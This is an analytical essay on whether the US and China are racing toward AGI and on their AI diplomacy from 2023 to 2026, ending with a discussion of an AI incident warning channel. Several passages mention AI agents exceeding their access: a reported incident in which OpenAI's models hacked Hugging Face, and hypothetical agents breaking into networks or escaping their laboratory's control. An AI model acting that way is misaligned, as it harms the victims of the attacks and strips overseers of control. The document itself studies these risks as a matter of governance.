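AGI mattered more to the Biden administration. Liu reports that after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, several senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. Axios later reported that, in private, Biden's team calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Werbach, a professor of legal studies, gives a milder account in which Biden's officials saw a race that the United States could lead but not necessarily win. The two accounts may differ because Axios described private conversations, while Werbach relies on public policy.

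President Trump's statements in 2026 are emphatic but vague about what the winner would gain. On 14 September he wrote, "We are leading China, and all others". *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that he has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins".

His government's conduct fits an economic contest best. Officials who thought AGI was near and decisive would have little reason to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese companies. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing. Werbach thinks it has been in a different race, in which spreading American technology, even to Chinese users, preserves American leverage over them. The Americans most clearly pursuing AGI are at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

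### What China's plans and laboratories aim for

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Later Chinese plans have focused on applying AI. Liu finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the national strategy that Beijing issued in the summer of 2025. The initiative is meant to spread AI through industry, mainly to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. But Werbach quotes its drafters describing AI as "a new focus of international competition".

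In its current five-year plan, released in March 2026, Beijing does mention AGI, promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any one approach. But the pledge still goes further than the AI+ plan, and "explore" could cover anything from a few university grants to a large programme.

The two countries differ partly in what they mean by AGI. The Chinese phrase for it, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer to "general-purpose AI" and suggests a tool with many uses. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can profit from such technologies by using them widely, even if somebody else invented them.

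Xi Jinping has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. Werbach contrasts this with American talk of winning or losing outright. The contrast is real but narrow. Xi plainly wants China to be ahead, but his phrase doesn't imply a point at which the contest ends.

In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that China is not racing towards AGI. They write that most of its influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think current methods are probably inadequate for reaching it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major state project to build it. Liu adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state effort would require. This evidence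 is public, so it cannot rule out a secret programme, although a large one would be hard to hide.

Chinese laboratories have more ambitious goals than those in the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, favour a different route. They argue that general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world. People who hold this view will invest in robots as well as larger language models.

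### What the figures can show

The two countries differ most in funding. The Stanford figures put American private investment at about 23 times China's, but they leave out government funds, which matter more in China. Liu similarly compares companies, noting that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Alibaba would have been a less lopsided example, since in February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. In any case, low spending is weak evidence of modest aims, because a company may want to build AGI but be unable to raise the money.

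Computing power, or compute, raises the same problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the compute in that dataset and China about 15 percent. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and both countries have built a great deal since. American chip restrictions also explain some of the difference. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers responded to those restrictions with models that need less compute. Their interest in efficiency may therefore reflect necessity as much as different goals.

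How a government allocates scarce chips is evidence of what it wants. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that Chinese policies aim to increase the supply of compute to companies of all sizes, whereas a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably reserve the best chips for one or two laboratories.

The gap between the best models is much smaller, but it is also hard to interpret. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese model by 2.7 percent on Arena, which uses a rating system much like the one in chess. If the leading model had a score of 1,500, its lead would be about 40 points, and people would prefer its answers about 56 percent of the time. These preferences are a poor guide to skills such as hacking or carrying out a long research project. A narrow gap also does not show whether Chinese developers want to overtake American ones or are content to follow closely at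 a lower price.

A comparison of hacking skills caused more alarm in Washington. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. The committees' chairmen wrote that Americans could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, especially cybersecurity. They cited a September test by an American developer, which found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in software, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose maker had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

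By that measure, the lag was still about five months. The larger change was in who could use such a model. The American developer had held Mythos Preview back, but Zhipu released its model with open weights, so anyone can download it, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute. A close follower that releases its weights can therefore create a serious danger without trying to win a race to AGI.

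The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts used to collect the models' answers. If so, Chinese developers might find it harder to move ahead than to catch up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that copying accounts for most Chinese advances, and points out that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers. It also reports that China leads in industrial robots, with 54 percent of the world's installations, and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The robots fit a strategy of using AI in factories. The electricity could equally power those factories or data centres for training AGI.

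The United States and China are growing apart in AI research. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. They compared the number of joint papers and citations between countries with the number expected if countries formed links at random, given how active each was overall. American and Chinese researchers worked together more often in absolute terms, but from 2000 to 2021 the total fell further below the expected level. Because this drift began long before the 2017 plan, talk of an AI race cannot be its original cause. Gallo and colleagues suggest that the two countries are holding back from each other. The rapid growth of research inside China might also explain some of the drift, since scientists there have more colleagues to work with at home.

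### Who promotes the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known case against the race story in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes its central claim, that the idea of the two countries racing to dominate the world through AI "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that no country can race alone, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who tell it benefit through investments or lighter regulation. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mainly among American companies.

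The following year Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied the part that technology companies had played, in *When the chips are down*. They traced how the industry used the China argument in advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings, and which policies it wanted in return. Liu's article, which draws on the study, includes these cases:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".
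- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He was testifying after a scandal over Facebook users' data.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
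- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan. It cited the rivalry in support of faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules, among other requests.

Military suppliers also benefited. Palantir and Scale AI both called for higher Pentagon spending on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race story a "critical asset" for American AI firms.

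These cases show who used the argument and what they stood to gain. They are weaker evidence that the argument changed policy, since officials had other reasons to worry about China, including its 2017 plan. Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Someone with a financial interest in a claim can still be right. Liu accepts that some believers in the race are sincere. She also discloses an interest of her own, since Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and funded research groups that shaped Biden's approach to China.

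Beijing has an interest in appearing not to race, because that would weaken the case for denying China chips. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for a slowdown that would include holding China back, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) looked for similar rhetoric in about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages into themes. Industry witnesses often expressed the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building AI serve the nation's values and interests. Senators took up all three beliefs, the last of which Leach calls "AI nationalism". William Dally,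 Nvidia's chief scientist, for instance, asked senators to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy.

The hearings are a useful record of how witnesses and senators talked, but the study is limited evidence of industry influence. Leach gives representative quotations but does not count how often each theme appeared. The paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the ten it classes as industry representatives were either just under half or nearly two-thirds of the total. Senators may also have held some of these beliefs before the hearings. Coons, for example, would probably have been suspicious of the Chinese Communist Party without hearing from a chip company.

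### The evidence that China is racing too

A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026), an American research institute, takes the opposite view to Ó hÉigeartaigh's. It describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers. On this view, the rivalry between states is real even though American laboratories are also competing with one another.

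The House committees make the most detailed recent case that the Chinese state is competing. Over seven months they obtained documents and briefings from three American companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool), received classified briefings and consulted AI developers. They report that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. The State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning making foreign users so dependent on Chinese technology that switching away becomes expensive.

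The chairmen started their inquiry because they believed that Chinese AI was following the path of Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment American carriers later had to remove at public expense, so their conclusions deserve some caution. But the strategy they describe is plausible and closely resembles what Sacks and Krishnan want for American technology. In this respect, the two governments do seem to want the same thing, users around the world. Washington is also starting to compete in the same way. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the United States needed more open-source models to counter China's, and the House committees recommend building an American alternative.

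Both countries also want military AI. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo wrote that the companies developing China's most advanced models were all civilian, "with little or no links to China's military". That was already in dispute. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department had said that Zhipu was helping to modernise China's armed forces and put it on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The House committees' report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force. The military can also use models without their makers' help. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, into a chatbot for military intelligence. American forces buy AI from Palantir and Scale AI for similar purposes. This is serious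 competition, but an army can gain a great deal from AI without AGI, so military use is weak evidence of whether either state is racing towards AGI.

The laboratories' stated goals are more direct evidence of an AGI race. If DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all want AGI and are only months behind the American frontier, they might reach it even if the government never makes it a target. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, thinks the laboratories are currently "racing along other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption, partly because they are short of chips and partly because Beijing wants AI widely used. That could change if they got enough chips to train larger models, or if Beijing decided that AGI mattered more than adoption.

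It is uncertain how quickly Beijing could change course. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that when DeepSeek and Zhipu released models close to the Western frontier in 2024, the government responded by promoting adoption even harder. A breakthrough therefore doesn't automatically turn China towards AGI, though China might change course if an American system seemed to threaten its security.

Outsiders could probably detect such a change. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race is under way partly because they do not see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. On its own, that could be a way to charge more for them. If Beijing also moved scarce chips from many companies to one or two laboratories, that would be a stronger sign of an AGI race.

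## What the two governments have agreed in talks since 2023

American and Chinese officials have held two confirmed rounds of talks on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in the United States in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at five meetings, from Woodside, California, in November 2023 to Shenzhen in November 2026. The results so far are a standing dialogue, a plan for an incident channel (a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents) and a shared position on nuclear weapons. Neither government has agreed in these talks to limit how it develops AI.

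Typically, the presidents agree at a summit that their governments should discuss AI, officials meet some months later, and each government publishes its own account. The delays come mostly after the summits, which have usually not specified who will do the work or what it should produce.

American negotiators have mainly wanted to discuss dangerous uses and accidents, such as terrorists obtaining powerful models, or AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) acting outside their operators' control. Chinese negotiators share some of these worries, but they also want a say in global rules for AI and relief from American export controls.

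### From Woodside to Lima

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI, according to Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*. In April 2024, Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, met Wang Yi in Beijing, and the two sides included a first government dialogue on AI in a five-point list of agreements, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported. The governments first used the channel six months after the Woodside meeting.

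That dialogue took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) that the two sides discussed AI's risks and its global governance. Sun considers the meeting important because it made AI a standing item in official talks.

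The talks produced little else. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that there was no joint statement, cooperation project or new set of rules. The American side called the talks "candid and constructive", and in diplomatic language "candid" usually means the sides disagreed openly.

The main reason was probably that each side would not discuss the other's chief complaint. American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls, and in Geneva they raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation protested against the American restrictions. The delegations also had no draft or project to finish, so nothing required them to meet again, and an American election was six months away.

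The governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations, where neither had to give the other anything. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among the co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Both resolutions passed without a vote. They are not binding and do not cover military uses.

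The Geneva meeting may still have led to the statement on human control over nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi issued in Lima in November 2024. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the meeting with that agreement. Biden had two months left in office, and his officials had no time to build on the statement.

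### How AI moved into the trade talks

Trump's administration held no official AI talks with China in 2025, but it negotiated repeatedly about trade. In a September 2026 explanation of the latest talks, China's Ministry of Commerce counted eight rounds since the start of 2025. The round in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025 produced a truce that suspended some tariffs and other trade measures until 10 November 2026. The trade negotiators were therefore the officials already meeting regularly when the two presidents wanted their governments to discuss AI again. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

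Unofficial contacts had continued in the meantime. For seven years, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, in which experts talk without representing their governments. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman describes the dialogue's setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" and says the political relationship between the governments is one of the main obstacles, even for academics.

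### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed this on 19 May when asked at a daily briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The report gives no date or agenda for the dialogue and does not name the delegations.

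The newsletter reports that Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three "most important achievements", along with those on trade and investment. Semafor reports that he called the two countries "AI superpowers" but insisted that America was still the undisputed leader.

Officials then took four months to hold a first session. In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation in September. Quartz (2026) repeated the report but noted that it relied on five unnamed sources and that the dates, participants and agenda were still open. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the negotiators to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns, to share AI research and to consider slowing the development of the most advanced models.

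### The first session under Bessent and He

The session was part of the eighth round of trade talks, held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). It was the second official dialogue, counting the Geneva talks.

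Bessent is the main source for what the negotiators covered. In a CNBC interview reported in Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Bessent hoped the two sides would now begin discussing protocols so that they could agree on the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. The "AI protocols" of May were therefore still a goal in September, and no draft is public.

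An accident that summer probably made the subject easier to raise, because officials from both countries could discuss the case without having to defend their own government's conduct. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than its agents and said that AI labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

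Xi's state visit to the United States ran from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his new name for AI, "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi said beside him that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) argues that the administration's public stance differs from its private diplomacy, since Bessent had just proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that affect national security.

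The White House released its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day.

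| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" (foreign ministry); before the end of November (commerce ministry) |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
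| Shared vocabulary | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

Apart from the names, the passages match so closely that officials probably worked from a common draft. A commitment's appearance in both texts is good evidence that the two governments agreed to it. The reported agreement on vocabulary appears in only one text, so it is only that government's claim. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", but Xi kept saying "AI" in the official Chinese accounts.

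The difference could matter because researchers already use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense, for AI far beyond human ability. An official who took "SI incidents" in that sense might conclude that the Hugging Face attack did not warrant a call. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had also not said which incidents should trigger a warning or what the warning should contain.

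The accounts differ on other subjects too. According to the White House, China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The Chinese commerce ministry says lower tariffs will help China import American coal in those years but gives no quantity. The White House also recorded American concerns about rare earth shortages, which are not among the foreign ministry's eight points.

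The two governments sometimes converge on wording. By September Washington had accepted "respect", Beijing's preferred word, in the shared description of the relationship, but China did not adopt "super intelligence" in return.

### Shenzhen and the session promised for November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that Trump and Xi would meet in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the annual meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, and advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

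The warning line was still a plan at this point. According to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV's account of the same speech, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), Bessent hopes to build the line with China. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, also spoke at the dinner and called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and for careful handling of differences.

The presidents met on 19 November for about an hour. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The only new agreement in the Chinese account is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

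Some headlines nevertheless reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an NBC interview with Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said both leaders had a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, then acknowledged that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The Chinese account mentions no guardrails. Because there is no official text, the phrase is best read as Trump's description of a friendly conversation. In a speech the same day, Trump rejected strong regulation of superintelligence, and three days earlier his administration had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips.

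It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November met as a separate session. Bessent told CNBC in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, which suggests a separate meeting. The Korea Times, however, interpreted the White House's promise of another exchange as a reference to the presidents' summit. The Chinese account of that summit does not mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin published an essay on what the dialogue should discuss next, with a caption that still listed the next session for November.

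The silence is more significant because the Chinese government did publicise comparable meetings. Its commerce ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days earlier, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and He may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without announcing it, but any such discussion produced no public result. The presidents' own conversation could generously be counted as keeping the September promise, but it lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to compare ways of testing models.

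### Trade officials or one senior negotiator

The 2026 negotiators are more senior than those at Geneva, and in that respect the arrangement comes closer to Rudd's idea of a negotiator for the whole relationship. A treasury secretary and a vice premier can settle matters that a department head has to refer to superiors.

The trade teams also meet often. Fudan University's researchers say the first round of AI talks followed the habits of diplomacy and scientific exchange, and that the change to the trade teams gave the talks a channel that was already frequent and stable. Without that channel, the presidents' agreement in May might have stalled, as the one at Woodside did. So far, though, the trade channel has produced one confirmed session on AI, the same number as the diplomats held.

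The Fudan researchers also expect the talks to lean towards trade and cover export controls as well as model governance. This is an improvement for Beijing on the Geneva talks, which excluded the controls. Discussing chips gives China a reason to keep attending, but its negotiators could also withhold agreement on, say, a definition of a serious incident until Washington loosened a chip rule. Roytburg reports that easing those rules was among Xi's main requests in September. Chinese observers quoted in Li and Qi (2026), *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*, call export controls and advanced chips "structural tensions" on which further progress depends.

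A second weakness is that the AI talks are now tied to the trade truce, which the two sides have extended only to 10 January 2027. If the truce lapsed and tariffs rose again, the rounds of talks that include the AI dialogue could also stop.

Rudd's advice looks strongest on military matters. The Chinese foreign ministry's text lists a planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately from the eight points, as a matter for the two armed forces. If an American company's agent broke into the network of a Chinese power company, Bessent and He might treat it as an accident to report while Chinese officers wondered whether it was the start of an attack. No official below the president on either side is clearly responsible for both questions, as Rudd's negotiators would be.

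The closest test of that scheme came under Biden. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Wang Yi, who ran the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, held long private meetings in 2023 and 2024. Their posts were almost exactly the ones Rudd had named. The Woodside and Lima summits and the Geneva AI talks took place in the same period. Officials in those posts could therefore get a statement about nuclear weapons before the presidents, which trade officials have not done. But they couldn't keep the AI dialogue going either. A sensible division might leave Bessent and He in charge of civilian AI and make someone above them responsible for anything that could look like an attack.

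### What analysts make of the results

Those who see progress mostly value the contact itself. After the Washington summit, analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the steps mattered even without a breakthrough because new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for AI cooperation promising and credited the Beijing summit with moving the subject into a more practical framework. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the two sides may prefer to start with easier matters such as farm trade, which could build trust.

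Others look for limits on what either country does and find none. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts thought modest steps were possible but doubted that substantial cooperation was likely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the Beijing summit produced few major new deals and left the strategic competition unchanged. Some of the sceptics in Semafor's account think a dialogue with China could backfire.

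The two groups disagree less about the facts than about what to expect from a first year. Contact between the governments was clearly better in 2026 than in 2025, but they did poorly at delivering what they had promised. In September they promised a dialogue, another exchange in November and an incident channel. By the end of November they had held the dialogue once, nobody had confirmed a second session, and neither government had shown that the channel was working.

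Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay suggests that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, and Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices has a similar focus. Progress on this subject would be easier to judge than progress in an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", which can succeed without changing anything. If the governments compared their rules for releasing models, they would soon learn whether they had any in common.

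### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of major economies, which the United States will host in Miami in mid-December. In September each said he intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. By the Miami summit, the trade truce will have less than a month left, and China's commerce ministry has said it hopes to use high-level trade contacts at the end of the year to find a way to extend it. The action plan promised in Shenzhen is also still due. The Chinese texts of September and November contain no AI item for Miami, so Bessent and He would have to add one to talks that already have a deadline.

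## How a warning channel for AI incidents would work

The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel is a single sentence, and no fuller text is public. Scott Bessent, who proposed the channel, has described it in two ways. Before the summit, he wanted a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that by 10 November he was describing a line on which either country could promptly report serious incidents involving its own models. Chinese police who caught terrorists using an American model would have something to report under the first version but not under the second.

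Neither government had defined "incident" or said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They have not set a deadline for replies either. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. American negotiators may not want much more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

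*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) treats the channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure that nobody can enforce. Each government will therefore use the channel only while it expects to gain from it, so its designers must give both governments reasons to use it.

### What made the Cold War arrangements work

Berkowitz mentions that some people have compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The original hotline was a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to send, decode and translate, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed on a direct line. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side's specialists translated the messages. Operators sent test messages around the clock to find any faults before a crisis.

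The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off to help. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have concluded that the United States was entering the war. But leaders could also use the hotline to lie. In December 1979, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and killed its leader, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops.

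The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and prescribed signals for risky manoeuvres. The two navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong. Serious incidents became rarer after the agreement. Naval officers handled the complaints themselves, mostly out of public view, and both navies risked losing ships and sailors in collisions.

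Under the 1988 ballistic missile launch notification agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had agreed in 1987 to set up. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes the present centres as secure links that operate day and night. A launch notice is easy to give because the sender knows the date in advance, the other side's satellites would see the launch anyway, and nobody has to admit a mistake. An AI incident is harder to report because it is unplanned, may be invisible from outside and usually embarrasses whoever reports it.

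An accurate warning can reach a government and still fail if it doesn't get to the people who need it. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached Russian radar crews. They saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine, and officers activated the case that lets the Russian president order a nuclear strike. An AI warning could fail in the same way if it reached a finance official but not the people defending military networks.

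### Why Chinese officials have left calls unanswered

The United States and China already have crisis lines, including one between their presidents and one between their defence ministries. The problem has usually been getting Chinese officials to answer, not the equipment. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to return his calls. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

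An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, and the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers the same day. China refused, saying that the shootdown had not created the proper atmosphere for dialogue. American officials saw the hotline as a safety measure, whereas their Chinese counterparts treated a call as a sign of goodwill that they could withhold.

The second reason is a lack of authority. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) quotes an article in which Carla Freeman explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A junior officer who answers the phone has little to gain and could say something the leadership later disowns.

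The same incident also shows that an explanation is of little use without evidence. Beijing said publicly that the balloon was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials rejected this and called it a spy balloon, but later thought that the wind probably had carried it over the continental United States. Beijing may therefore have been right about the route but wrong about the purpose, and it offered nothing that would have let Washington tell which part was true.

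China does give warnings when it controls the timing and has nothing to apologise for. It has exchanged missile launch notices with Russia under a 2009 agreement, and it told Washington before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that China, in its account of the May 2026 summit, also called for better use of communication channels, including military ones. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in September that the two militaries wanted to conclude their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

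### Detection depends on companies

A complete exchange on the AI line would have seven steps: detection, a decision on whether the incident meets a threshold, a call to a named contact, a standard message, technical confirmation, a reply and a follow-up. Detection is already a problem because a company, rather than the government, usually has the facts. Unlike a Soviet general, who knew when his own missiles would be launched, an American official may not know that a laboratory has lost control of an agent.

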